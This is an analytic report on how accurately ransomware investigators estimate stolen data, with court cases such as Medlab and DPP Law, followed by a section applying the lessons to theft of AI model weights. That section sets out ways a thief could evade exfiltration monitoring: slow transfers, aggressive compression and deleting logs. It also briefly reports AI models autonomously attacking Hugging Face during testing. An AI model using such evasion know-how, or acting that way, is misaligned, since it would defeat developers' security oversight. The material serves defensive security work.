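### The cases that can be compared

Four cases have both a first estimate and a later figure. The ratio in the table is the later figure divided by the first estimate, so if the later figure is right, a ratio of 2 means the first estimate was half the true amount.

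| Case | First estimate | Basis | Attackers' claim | Later evidence | Ratio | Cause of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capita, as controller | 1,096,942 people | Contractor's forensic review | – | 631,816 people | 0.58 | Duplicates in the first count |
| Capita, as processor | 2,940,554 people | Contractor's forensic review | – | 6,024,221 people | 2.05 | Pension services not analysed, and possibly other errors |
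| Change Healthcare | About 113 million people | Chief executive's "maybe a third" of Americans | – | 192.7 million people | 1.7 | Rough early figure, incomplete review |
| Asahi | 18 sets of data confirmed, 1,914,000 possible | Company's investigation | 27 GB, not comparable | 115,513 sets confirmed | 6,417 for the confirmed figure, 0.06 for the possible one | Further investigation |
| British Library | 440 GB sent | Internet provider's traffic records | About 637 GB | 573 GB published | 1.3 | Unexplained, but compression would account for it |

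Only the last row involves a byte count, and its ratio probably reflects compression more than accuracy. The other rows cover counts of people, and the companies supplied all the later figures. The errors with known causes came from duplicates and unreviewed files, and better firewall logs wouldn't have prevented them.

The totals rose at Capita, Change Healthcare and Asahi, but three cases are very weak evidence that first counts of people are usually too low. If first counts were equally likely to be too high or too low, there would be a one in eight chance of all three being too low. By the calculation used earlier for randomly chosen files, three out of three is consistent, at the 95% level, with as few as 37% of first counts being too low.

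Even that calculation assumes the cases were chosen at random, and these became well known because they were large or badly handled. A count of confirmed leaks, like Asahi's, also can't fall far, because it starts with the few items that investigators have already proved were leaked. It grows as they prove more, so a later increase doesn't show that they made a mistake.

It is unclear whether anyone has systematically studied these estimates. The Dutch study of 452 attacks covered whether attackers had stolen any data, not the accuracy of estimates.

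In a proper study, researchers would have to choose the attacks before anyone knew which victims' data would appear online. They would record each estimate at fixed points, such as one week and three months after the attack, along with its range and the gaps in the evidence. They would then compare the estimated byte counts with complete published archives, and report victims without a complete leak as unresolved instead of dropping them. They would need about 96 attacks with a usable outcome to measure the share of underestimates to within ten percentage points. Large incident-response firms probably see enough attacks for such a sample, but their clients have little reason to let them publish the results.

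## When investigators found no theft and the data was then published

A false negative is a finding that attackers stole nothing when they did. It can do more harm than underestimating the amount stolen, because a company that believes nothing was stolen generally warns nobody. Most known cases came to light because the attackers published the data, so they can't show how often such findings are wrong. But official records of two cases describe what the investigators checked and what they missed.

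### One hour of logs at Medlab

Medlab was an Australian pathology business whose work included prenatal genetic testing and tests for sexually transmitted diseases. A much larger company, Australian Clinical Labs (ACL), bought it in December 2021. The attack came two months later, and the fullest account of it is Halley's (2025) Federal Court judgment in *Australian Information Commissioner v Australian Clinical Labs Limited (No 2)*.

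At about five in the morning on 25 February 2022, an employee trying to log in found a ransom note from the Quantum group. The attackers wrote that they had "downloaded a huge volume of information" and would post it in 48 hours if the company didn't negotiate, according to the Australian Information Commissioner, who brought the case. That afternoon ACL called in its security contractor, StickmanCyber. Before midnight the contractor had called the threat to publish "merely a scare tactic" and suggested preparing a statement that no data had left the network, but ACL didn't act on that suggestion.

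StickmanCyber spent 44.5 hours on the case. It last searched the dark web on 1 March, only two days after the attackers' deadline.

The firewalls kept one hour of logs. By the Commissioner's account, ACL started checking them at around nine, so the logs went back to about eight, three hours after the employee found the ransom note. Attackers normally upload data before they encrypt the network, so the upload had probably finished before the logs began. In that case, the logs would have looked the same whether the attackers had taken 86 GB or nothing.

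Staff stated the finding more firmly as they passed it on. On 21 March the head of the IT response told ACL's chief information officer that they "did not see any high data transmission on the firewall". In a later email, the same person wrote that, as far as the IT department knew, no personal information had been lost or accessed without authorisation. On 29 March the chief information officer told the board that "no exfiltration of data was detected out of the network". In the passages quoted in the court documents, nobody mentions that the log covered one hour.

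By 16 June the attackers had published 86 GB of Medlab's data, including health records and passport numbers. The data covered more than 223,000 people. The government's cyber security centre, which alerted ACL that morning, put the volume at about 80 GB. The two figures probably describe the same files, since 86 GB is 80 GiB.

The centre had also contacted ACL on 25 March, after a tip that Medlab might be a ransomware victim. ACL replied that it didn't believe any data had left its systems. The Commissioner alleged that ACL neither reopened its investigation nor asked the centre for more information.

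### Why the court found the assessment inadequate

Halley gave four reasons. StickmanCyber had monitored only 3 of at least 127 affected computers. It had reviewed only one firewall log, which it didn't access until about four hours after someone first downloaded the ransom demand. It hadn't investigated the Quantum group's usual methods to see whether theft was likely, and it had made only a limited check for ways the attackers might have kept access to the network.

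ACL knew how limited this work was, so the judge found it unreasonable for ACL to rely on the contractor's advice alone. The court ordered ACL to pay A$5.8 million, including A$800,000 for the inadequate assessment and A$800,000 for notifying the Commissioner late. ACL had admitted the breaches and agreed the facts beforehand, so the court held no contested hearing on the quality of the forensic work.

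Even "3 of 127" probably overstates what the monitoring covered. Software installed after an attack mainly records later activity, so it could have detected a second theft more easily than the first.

Better evidence may have been hard to find by then. Microsoft had ended support in January 2020 for the version of Windows on Medlab's network server, so it was probably Windows Server 2008 or 2008 R2. Both are older than SRUM, so the server wouldn't have had it. The Commissioner also alleged that ACL wiped infected machines without imaging them first. The internet provider's usage graph might still have helped. Sending 86 GB takes about an hour at 200 megabits per second and nearly ten hours at 20, and either would probably stand out in a pathology company's night-time traffic.

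### A firewall that didn't record outbound traffic

DPP Law, a Merseyside firm, defends people accused of crimes, including sexual offences. On 4 June 2022 its email server stopped working and staff lost access to the network. Its IT supplier suspected ransomware, although nobody had demanded payment. Over the next week the firm reviewed its firewall and server logs and concluded that no data had left its network, according to the Law Gazette.

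ITPro's *Hacked law firm 'didn't think it was a data breach'* reports that DPP's firewall wasn't recording outbound traffic at the time. Medlab's log was too short, but a longer log wouldn't have helped DPP because it still wouldn't have shown an upload.

On 15 July the National Crime Agency told DPP that three folders of its data, totalling 32.4 GB, were on the dark web. Legal Futures' *ICO fines law firm £60,000 after dark web publishes client data*, which draws on the regulator's penalty notice, lists court bundles, photographs and police body-camera footage among the files, which exposed details of 682 clients and 109 experts. One client, accused of sexually assaulting a child, told the regulator, "I'm now a prisoner in my own home again."

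DPP reported the breach on 17 July, 43 days after the attack. In April 2025 the ICO fined it £60,000 for poor security and for missing the 72-hour reporting deadline. According to the ICO's *Law firm fined £60,000 following cyber attack* (2025), DPP hadn't considered the loss of access to personal information to be a data breach. But losing access to personal data can be a reportable breach in itself, as it was for the agricultural company in the EDPB's guidelines. DPP might therefore have had to report the attack even if no data had been stolen.

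DPP said it disagreed with the ICO's conclusions and would appeal. It stressed that it had cooperated fully and held recognised certificates for legal practice management and cyber security. The attackers got in through an administrator account for an old case management system, and the firm said it had followed the advice of the company that set it up. It also admitted being "totally reliant" on outside IT contractors. In these points, DPP addressed how the attackers got in but did not defend the log review.

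The appeal appears to have failed. Rose (2026), in *Law firm fails in appeal against £60k fine for major data breach*, reported on 20 November that a tribunal had upheld a £60,000 fine against a law firm and considered its deterrent element justified. The amount and circumstances match DPP's case.

### Columbus and the "unusable" data

In August 2024, officials in Columbus, Ohio, accepted that the Rhysida group had stolen data but wrongly said that nobody could use it.

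Rhysida claimed to have 6.5 TB of data, tried to auction it for 30 Bitcoin (about $1.9 million), and then published part of it. On 13 August, the mayor of Columbus, Andrew Ginther, told reporters that the personal data online was "either encrypted or corrupted". He called this discovery a "breakthrough" in the forensic investigation, according to StateScoop's *Data stolen in Columbus, Ohio, ransomware attack likely ‘unusable,’ mayor says*. Newsday reported that the city's forensic work also suggested the group had far less data than it claimed.

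The next day David Leroy Ross, a security researcher also known as Connor Goodwolf, revealed that the leak contained personal information about hundreds of thousands of people, according to Security Affairs. Ross had downloaded the files and gave journalists examples. On 17 August Ginther withdrew the claim, saying it had been the best information available at the time. The published files included a city prosecutor's database with details of victims and witnesses, according to WYSU (2024). The attack affected about 500,000 people.

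Ginther's claim may have been partly true. According to ABC News' *Mayor of Columbus, Ohio, says ransomware attackers stole corrupted, unusable data*, the city had learned that *most* of the published data was corrupted or encrypted, and the mayor said that no personal information about city workers was online. The second statement doesn't follow from the first. SiliconANGLE (2024) reports that Rhysida published 45% of the stolen data, some 260,000 documents, which is about 2.9 TB if the group's claimed total was right. Even if 90% of that was unreadable, the remaining 290 GB would be about nine times as much as DPP lost.

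Opening a sample of the files wouldn't have ruled this out either. Suppose reviewers open 300 of the 260,000 documents at random and can't read any of them. At the 95% confidence level, up to 1% of the documents, or about 2,600, could still be readable. The prosecutor's database could easily be among them. Reviewers could also mistake a database for a corrupted file if they don't have the special software needed to open it.

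Unlike Medlab and DPP, Columbus could check the stolen files. Searching everything Rhysida had published for unencrypted names and social security numbers would have been a much better test than making a judgment about the typical file.

### What finding nothing is worth

Finding no evidence of theft counts against a theft only if the records would have shown one. The larger the share of thefts those records would reveal, the more it counts.

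Suppose theft is 80% likely before anyone investigates, which is close to Mandiant's rate of 77% for confirmed and suspected thefts. Suppose also that investigators can detect 20% of thefts from the surviving records. In 100 such attacks, the attackers steal data in 80, and investigators detect 16 of those thefts and miss 64. Investigators therefore find nothing in 84 attacks, made up of the 64 missed thefts and the 20 attacks without theft. Attackers stole data in 76% of those 84, so finding nothing lowers the probability of theft by only four percentage points.

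If *p* is the probability of theft beforehand and *d* is the share of thefts that the records would reveal, the probability of theft after finding nothing is:

*p*(1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *pd*)

This assumes that investigators never mistake innocent traffic for a theft. The last column below starts from 54%, the combined rate of confirmed and possible thefts in Sophos' ransomware cases.

| Share of thefts the records would reveal | Probability of theft after finding nothing, if 80% beforehand | If 54% beforehand |
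|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 54% |
| 20% | 76% | 48% |
| 50% | 67% | 37% |
| 90% | 29% | 11% |
| 99% | 4% | 1% |

DPP's firewall log belongs in the first row because it couldn't have revealed any upload. Medlab's log was only slightly more useful because it covered just one hour. If one upload in 20 had run during that hour, finding nothing would have lowered the probability of theft from 80% to about 79%.

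The criticisms in the Medlab judgment affect both inputs. The unmonitored computers and the single firewall log made *d* small. Research into the Quantum group's habits would have given a better value for *p*.

Nobody has measured *d* for typical company networks, so investigators have to estimate it from what their records cover. Dividing the hours covered by the total hours can give the wrong figure, because attackers don't upload at random times. In the invented attack used earlier to show gaps in coverage, the main firewall's log covered 60 of 96 hours, or 63%. Those were the last 60 hours before encryption, when attackers are most likely to upload, so the log would probably reveal more than 63% of thefts over that line.

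A second source helps most when it covers what the first one misses. If the firewall log and SRUM would each reveal 80% of thefts and missed them independently, both would miss only 4%. Finding nothing in either would then lower an 80% probability of theft to about 14%. But the gaps often overlap. If one theft in ten would take data from a storage device without SRUM over an unlogged connection, the two sources together could reveal at most 90% of thefts, and the probability would stay at about 29% or higher.

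Small thefts are also easier to miss. In the RansomHub attack that The DFIR Report described, only about 2 GB left the network. A company whose ordinary traffic varies by 6 GB from one Saturday to the next could easily overlook that, although it would notice 500 GB. Investigators who find no theft should therefore state the size they can rule out, such as "no upload larger than 10 GB".

### When a finding of no theft is justified

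Attackers sometimes take nothing, as the Akira group admitted in one negotiation. A company with good evidence that no data was taken should be able to report that, and the EDPB's draft breach form allows it.

The strongest case would combine a short attack with complete records of outgoing traffic. Suppose attackers log in to an accountancy firm through its VPN at 13:10, and staff disconnect both internet lines at 15:55 the same day, fifteen minutes after the ransomware starts. The firewall logs every session on both lines and sends copies to a log server that the attackers never reach. Ninety days of VPN and firewall records show no sign of an earlier break-in.

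The firewall recorded 9.4 GB leaving in those two hours and 45 minutes. Investigators trace 9.1 GB of it to the firm's email and backup providers, whose records match. Of the remaining 300 MB, 40 MB went to the attackers' computer through the VPN and the rest to ordinary websites. SRUM on the workstations shows no unfamiliar program sending data and no connection to an unknown Wi-Fi network.

This is good evidence that no large theft took place, because the attackers could have received at most about 300 MB. But that is enough for a 20 MB spreadsheet with 40,000 names, like the one in the first section's example. To say that no personal data left, the firm would also need something like a complete file-access log showing that the attackers never opened the files containing it.

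The investigators should also check that the firewall records uploads. They can send a file of known size from a server to an outside address, once over each line, and look for it in the log. DPP could have discovered its problem this way in a few minutes. The settings may have changed since the attack, so the investigators should confirm that the log from that day contains ordinary web browsing.

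Weaker records can be enough when theft was unlikely to begin with. Suppose staff interrupted an attack within minutes and investigators put the probability of theft at 20%. If they then find no sign of theft in records that would reveal 90% of thefts, the probability falls to about 2%. Investigators need separate evidence for the 20%, though, because the first visible sign of an attack may come days after the attackers got in.

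A company that reports no theft should keep watching the group's leak site for several months, because Medlab's data was found online 15 weeks after StickmanCyber's last search. It should also reopen the investigation if it receives a credible warning, such as the one ACL received in March. The company should state what it checked, so that people can recognize when new evidence calls for another look. "We found no upload larger than 10 GB in complete records for both internet lines from Monday to Friday" gives a board much more information than "no exfiltration detected", and anyone who later learns of a third line will know that the finding no longer holds.

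## What the ransomware record implies for stolen model weights

Most ransomware victims have to work out which files the attackers took. An AI developer that suspects a theft of model weights already knows which files the thief would want and exactly how large they are, so its investigation can be narrower. In most other ways, the investigation would probably be harder.

### How large a model is

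The size of a model's weights depends on how many numbers, called parameters, they contain and how many bits the developer uses to store each one:

size in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers often train a model with 16 bits per parameter, then round the parameters to 8 or 4 bits so the model needs less memory to run. This rounding, known as quantization, usually makes the model slightly less accurate. Large 4, whose weights the French company Mistral released in October 2026, has a trillion parameters. A model of that size takes up 2,000 GB at 16 bits, 1,000 GB at 8 bits and 500 GB at 4.

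Real files differ a little from the formula. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters in a 4-bit format called MXFP4, so the formula gives 1,400 GB. A copy on Hugging Face, a site where people share models, takes up about 1,560 GB, or 11% more. MXFP4 adds an 8-bit scaling factor for every 32 parameters, which raises the average to 4.25 bits per parameter and the total to about 1,488 GB. The remaining 72 GB or so probably comes from parts of the model that Moonshot stored at higher precision. At the same ratio, a 4-bit copy of a trillion-parameter model would take up about 557 GB.

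By contrast, the formula seems to overestimate the size of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, mostly at 8 bits. *To Compress or Not?* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the model's size as 623 GB, 7% less than the formula's 671 GB. The difference probably comes from the common mistake of labelling gibibytes as gigabytes, since 671 GB is 625 GiB.

The formula is mainly useful to outsiders and for working out the size of copies the developer never made. The developer's own investigators don't need it, because they can read each file's size off the disk.

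### Which copies would fit

In the earlier example of an invented German company, the firewall confirmed 400 GB, the best estimate was 540 GB, and the line could carry at most 810 GB in nine hours, or about 789 GB without packet headers. Suppose the company had been an AI developer with a trillion-parameter model.

A 4-bit copy would be 500 to 557 GB, which would fit and is close to the best estimate. A full 16-bit copy is about 2.5 times too large. An 8-bit copy is also too large, but attackers could use lossless compression to shrink it without changing the weights.

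Whether that would be enough depends on the 8-bit format. Yang and colleagues compressed language models stored in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, and reduced their size by 9.8% to 14.8%. That would leave 852 to 902 GB, which is still too much. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression* that weights stored as 8-bit integers typically shrink to 4 or 5 bits each. At that rate, the compressed weights would take up 500 to 625 GB and fit easily.

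The difference comes from how each format uses its bits. An FP8 number has a sign, an exponent that gives its rough size and a mantissa that gives its digits. Yang and colleagues compress only the exponent, which takes up 4 of the 8 bits and contains about 2 to 3 bits of information, so there isn't much to save. In a simple integer format, the steps between values have to be wide enough to reach a few unusually large weights. Most weights then land on a handful of values near zero, and this repetition makes them compress well. Some integer formats scale small groups of weights separately, which wastes fewer bits and leaves less to compress.

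| Copy of a trillion-parameter model | Uncompressed | After lossless compression | Fits in 789 GB? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2,000 GB | 1,250–1,500 GB | No |
| 8-bit floating-point | 1,000 GB | 852–902 GB | No |
| 8-bit integer, scaled in groups | 1,000 GB | 769–909 GB | Only at the best ratios |
| 8-bit integer, simple | 1,000 GB | 500–625 GB | Yes |
| 4-bit integer, scaled in groups | 500 GB | 385–455 GB | Yes, even uncompressed |

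The second row comes from Yang and colleagues and the others from Tan and colleagues. Yang and colleagues also report a saving of 26.9%, which would shrink the 8-bit copy to 731 GB, under the limit, but that figure is for a model that generates video.

Tan and colleagues used a compression method designed for weights. They estimate that gzip, an ordinary compression program, is 80 to 90% as efficient as the theoretical limit. If the simple 8-bit integers contain 5 bits of information each and gzip is 80% efficient, the compressed copy is 781 GB and only just fits. Instead of relying on published ratios, a developer can compress its own weights with a few common programs and measure the results, much as a ransomware victim can compress a backup of the stolen folders.

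All of this assumes that the thief wants an exact copy. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that exact methods need more bits per parameter than methods that allow tiny changes, and thieves may accept larger changes. Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* stores Kimi K3 at about 2.5 bits per parameter, or about 313 GB per trillion parameters. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) shows that a thief willing to repair the model with further training could make the copy many times smaller than the usual formats allow. Its main experiments used models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, so it's uncertain how well this works on a model a hundred times larger, though there were some signs that larger models are easier to compress.

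An upper bound on the amount of data stolen can rule out theft of particular copies of the model, such as the full 16-bit one, but it can rule out theft of the model in any usable form only if the bound is very low.

### Why a matching volume isn't proof

If a developer's model takes up 557 GB, a 540 GB upload is suspicious, but it is weak evidence that the weights were taken because so many other sizes would also match. The upload could be a 4-bit copy or a compressed 8-bit copy. Half of a compressed 16-bit copy would be 625 to 750 GB, and half of a compressed FP8 copy would be 426 to 451 GB. Almost any volume between 400 and 810 GB matches some full or partial copy of the model. The upload could also be other data, since a developer has many large collections, such as training text, backups and experiment results.

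Suppose investigators think there is a 1% chance that a particular unexplained upload contained weights. If it did, its size would certainly match one of the possible copies. If it contained something else, there is a 20% chance that its size would match anyway. After finding a match, the probability that the upload contained weights is 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2), or about 5%. That justifies looking further, but there is still about a 95% chance that the upload contained something else.

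The sizes of individual files would be better evidence than the total. The Kimi K3 release has 96 numbered weight files, and nearly all of those listed are 17 GB or 16.6 GB, with every fourth file the smaller size. If a thief sent such files unchanged over separate connections, the firewall log would show the same pattern, which few other data sets would produce. Packing the files into archives first would destroy the pattern, so its absence would be weak evidence that no weights were stolen.

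Records of who read the weights can also help. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, wrote in a 2025 security report that employees who need access to weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and that the permission expires automatically. If an unexplained upload started ten minutes after one of these approvals, investigators would know whose account and computer to examine first. But the servers that run a model have to load its weights, so a thief who controls one might not need anyone's approval.

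### What a spy would do differently

The most serious difference is that a government that steals a model to use it privately has no reason to reveal the theft. Companies like Medlab learned that they had missed a theft only because the stolen files appeared online. A developer that wrongly concluded nothing was taken might never find out, and other developers couldn't learn from its mistake.

Brown and colleagues suggest a forensic watermark as a partial remedy. This is a hidden pattern in the weights that lets the developer recognise a copy, and they consider it cheap and reasonably robust. Like ransomware leak sites, it could provide evidence after the theft, but only if the developer can examine the stolen model. If the thief runs the model on a closed government network, the developer won't be able to check for the watermark.

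A spy also has no reason to encrypt anything. A ransomware victim learns of the attack from the encryption, usually within hours of the upload, while the firewall may still have a record of it. A developer whose systems keep running normally has no such prompt to save its logs.

Spies also have time to work slowly. Sending 500 GB over 90 days averages 5.6 GB a day, less than the normal variation in many companies' traffic. A firewall that keeps seven days of logs would have records of only 39 GB of the transfer, which doesn't match the size of any ordinary copy of the model.

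Working slowly raises the risk of detection. Brown and colleagues use a model in which a thief has a fixed chance *p* of being detected each day, so a theft that takes *T* days succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)*ᵀ*. If *p* is 1%, a 90-day theft succeeds about 40% of the time. If the thief shrinks the copy to a tenth of its size and finishes in nine days, the chance of success rises to 91%. The fixed daily chance is a simplification, because a developer may become suspicious after one odd day and start watching more closely.

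State attackers may also destroy more of the evidence. An intelligence service with months inside a network has time to find and delete the SRUM databases and change journals that hurried criminals often miss, or to avoid creating records at all.

Many of those records wouldn't exist. Developers mostly train and run large models on Linux servers, often in a cloud provider's data centre, and Linux has no SRUM and doesn't normally keep a history of how many bytes each program sent. Cloud providers can record each machine's traffic in flow logs, which are similar to a router's flow records, but the customer often has to turn them on. With these logs turned on, an investigator would have a good count of the bytes but little idea which program sent them.

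Legitimate traffic also makes it harder to estimate how much was stolen. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) says the attacker's main advantage is that users expect to make an extremely large number of requests to the model each day, all of which produce outgoing data. A developer may also send complete copies of its weights to other companies' data centres to serve customers there. An upload to a cloud provider that exactly matches the size of the weights could therefore be legitimate, and investigators would have to compare it with a list of approved transfers.

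A partial theft of model weights is harder to interpret than a partial theft of documents. Stealing half of a personnel drive harms about half the staff. Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less than the whole, since a model with missing layers generally won't work. A lower bound of 400 GB on the amount stolen would therefore be much less alarming if the smallest usable copy were 900 GB. But a thief could come back for the rest, and investigators who treat each upload as a separate incident could dismiss three uploads as too small to matter even if together they made up a usable copy. A partial copy might also reveal how the developer designed the model.

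Some thefts would leave no useful byte count. A 4-bit copy of a trillion-parameter model fits on a one-terabyte portable drive, which an insider could carry out of the building. Some of the methods that make a model better could leak in a short conversation or through a glimpse of a screen, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report for the American research institute RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026).

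### Limits on outgoing data

Developers can make the investigation easier by limiting how much data can leave their systems. In May 2025, Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict the flow of data out of the systems that hold its weights. Because weights are so large, a low enough limit forces a thief to either take a long time or cause a spike in traffic that security systems can block. The company aims to set the limit so low that even an attacker who has otherwise broken in would find it very difficult to steal the weights before anyone notices. It didn't claim to have reached that point, and it didn't publish the limit.

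Anthropic's longer report says that introducing the controls forced the company to find out how data was leaving its systems, which improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. Knowing how data leaves may be as valuable to an investigator as the limit itself. DPP Law and the invented company with a forgotten second line both had routes that nobody was measuring. The report also describes central logging with automatic alerts and a requirement that partners hosting the models keep audit logs. It says Anthropic may eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

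The protections are part of a standard called ASL-3, which covers criminals, corporate spies and state groups that attack many targets indiscriminately, but not states that specifically target Anthropic or insiders working for those states. The excluded attackers are the most likely to send data slowly and never publish it. The controls might still stop some of them, but Anthropic didn't assume they would when it designed the standard. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the company's 2026 safety policy, says Anthropic has committed to keep at least these protections for models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do.

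The idea of limiting outgoing data is older than these controls. In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published RAND's first full report on securing model weights. The report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack weights and defines five levels of security against them, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a co-author's company. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) cites the RAND report as one source for limits on outgoing data and explains that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB over the network.

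A developer that limits outbound traffic can calculate the most an attacker could have taken as in the ransomware cases, using its own limit instead of the line speed. Suppose the limit allows at most 5 GB a day of unexplained traffic. Copying 500 GB of weights would take 100 days, and an attacker who was inside for 30 days could have taken at most 150 GB. Without the limit, a single 200-megabit-per-second line could carry 2.16 TB in one day, and real criminals have moved similar amounts. The roughly 975 GB that attackers took from Capita is nearly the size of two 4-bit copies of a trillion-parameter model.

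A strict limit can also block paying customers. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes compressing the model's answers before they leave, since ordinary language compresses much better than weights do. The developer could then lower the limit without blocking customers, leaving a thief less room to hide data among the answers.

Other researchers want to check the model's answers directly. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* argues that the defender benefits because what a model computes and sends is predictable. Its scenario excludes theft through a developer's laptop and theft of the physical machine, so this kind of monitoring covers only one route for stealing weights. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) tested a similar approach and found that how easily a monitor can detect a theft depends partly on the model.

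To help with investigations that start months late, a developer could keep a daily total of the bytes each machine sends. Each total takes up perhaps 100 bytes, so 10,000 machines would produce about 365 MB a year. There's little reason to delete these totals after 90 days, even if the full logs are too large to keep. The totals wouldn't show where the data went, but they could show that one server had sent 5 GB a day more than its neighbours since March.

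### Has anyone stolen a model's weights?

There doesn't appear to be a publicly confirmed case from 2025 or 2026 of someone stealing a leading developer's unreleased weights, though some incidents from 2026 are easy to mistake for one. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), US agencies said in September that six AI companies based in China had extracted capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale through distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers. Distillation can copy some of a model's capabilities, but the weights stay on the developer's servers, so a search for a 500 GB upload would not detect it.

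*AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Hugging Face detected an autonomous attack on its systems in July, and that OpenAI revealed days later that its own models had carried it out during internal testing. The attack breached a company that stores a great many models, most of them already public, but it isn't a known theft of a developer's secret weights.

The best-known leaks of weights are older. In early 2023 Meta shared its first Llama model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted a copy online. In January 2024 a quantized version of a Mistral model appeared online, and the company's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. Both leaks became known because somebody published the files, which is also how most missed ransomware thefts become known. If spies stole weights and kept quiet,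 the public record would probably look much the same, so the lack of a confirmed case in 2025 or 2026 is weak evidence that nobody stole any weights in those years.

### Is ransomware a fair benchmark?

Nobody seems to have tested whether the ransomware record predicts how well investigators would measure a theft of model weights, so the arguments on both sides are inferences.

One reason to apply the ransomware record to stolen model weights is that the physical limits are identical. A network connection carries data at the same rate whether it contains passport scans or model parameters, and packet headers, running totals and time zones cause the same errors in estimates. The organisational failures probably carry over as well. An AI developer could keep its logs for too short a time or overlook a network route, or a report that staff saw nothing in the last hour could reach the board as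 a claim that nothing was taken. There is also no better record, because few other data thieves publish what they took.

The strongest argument against applying the ransomware record to stolen weights concerns error rates. The largest known errors in the ransomware cases were in counts of people, and these have no real equivalent for a model, which is a single known set of files. For data volume, the record offers little more than the British Library's byte count, which is not enough to derive an error rate. Capita's doubled count, for instance, is not evidence that a developer's estimate of stolen weights could be out by a factor of two.

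The victims differ too. Medlab kept one hour of firewall logs. Anthropic reported in 2025 that 5.2% of its employees worked on security or closely related jobs, and a company like that should keep far better records. But its attackers may also be far more careful than a ransomware group, and it's hard to say which difference matters more.

Ransomware cases are probably more useful for identifying mistakes to check for than for estimating error rates. Some investigators have missed thefts even when the attackers left a ransom note, which suggests that investigators should have considerably better records before concluding that a much quieter attacker took nothing.

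Developers could produce a better benchmark themselves. Anthropic already runs exercises in which a team simulates attacks on its systems. The team could secretly send out a dummy file the size of a model, and investigators would have to commit to a range for the amount taken before learning the true figure. Repeating this at different sizes and speeds would measure how accurate the byte counts are and what share of thefts investigators could detect from the logs, neither of which can be measured from the ransomware record. If investigators caught 20 out of 20, the true detection rate for similar thefts would be at least 86% at the 95% confidence level. That rate might not apply to theft by a foreign intelligence service, which may have methods the team doesn't know about and so couldn't copy.
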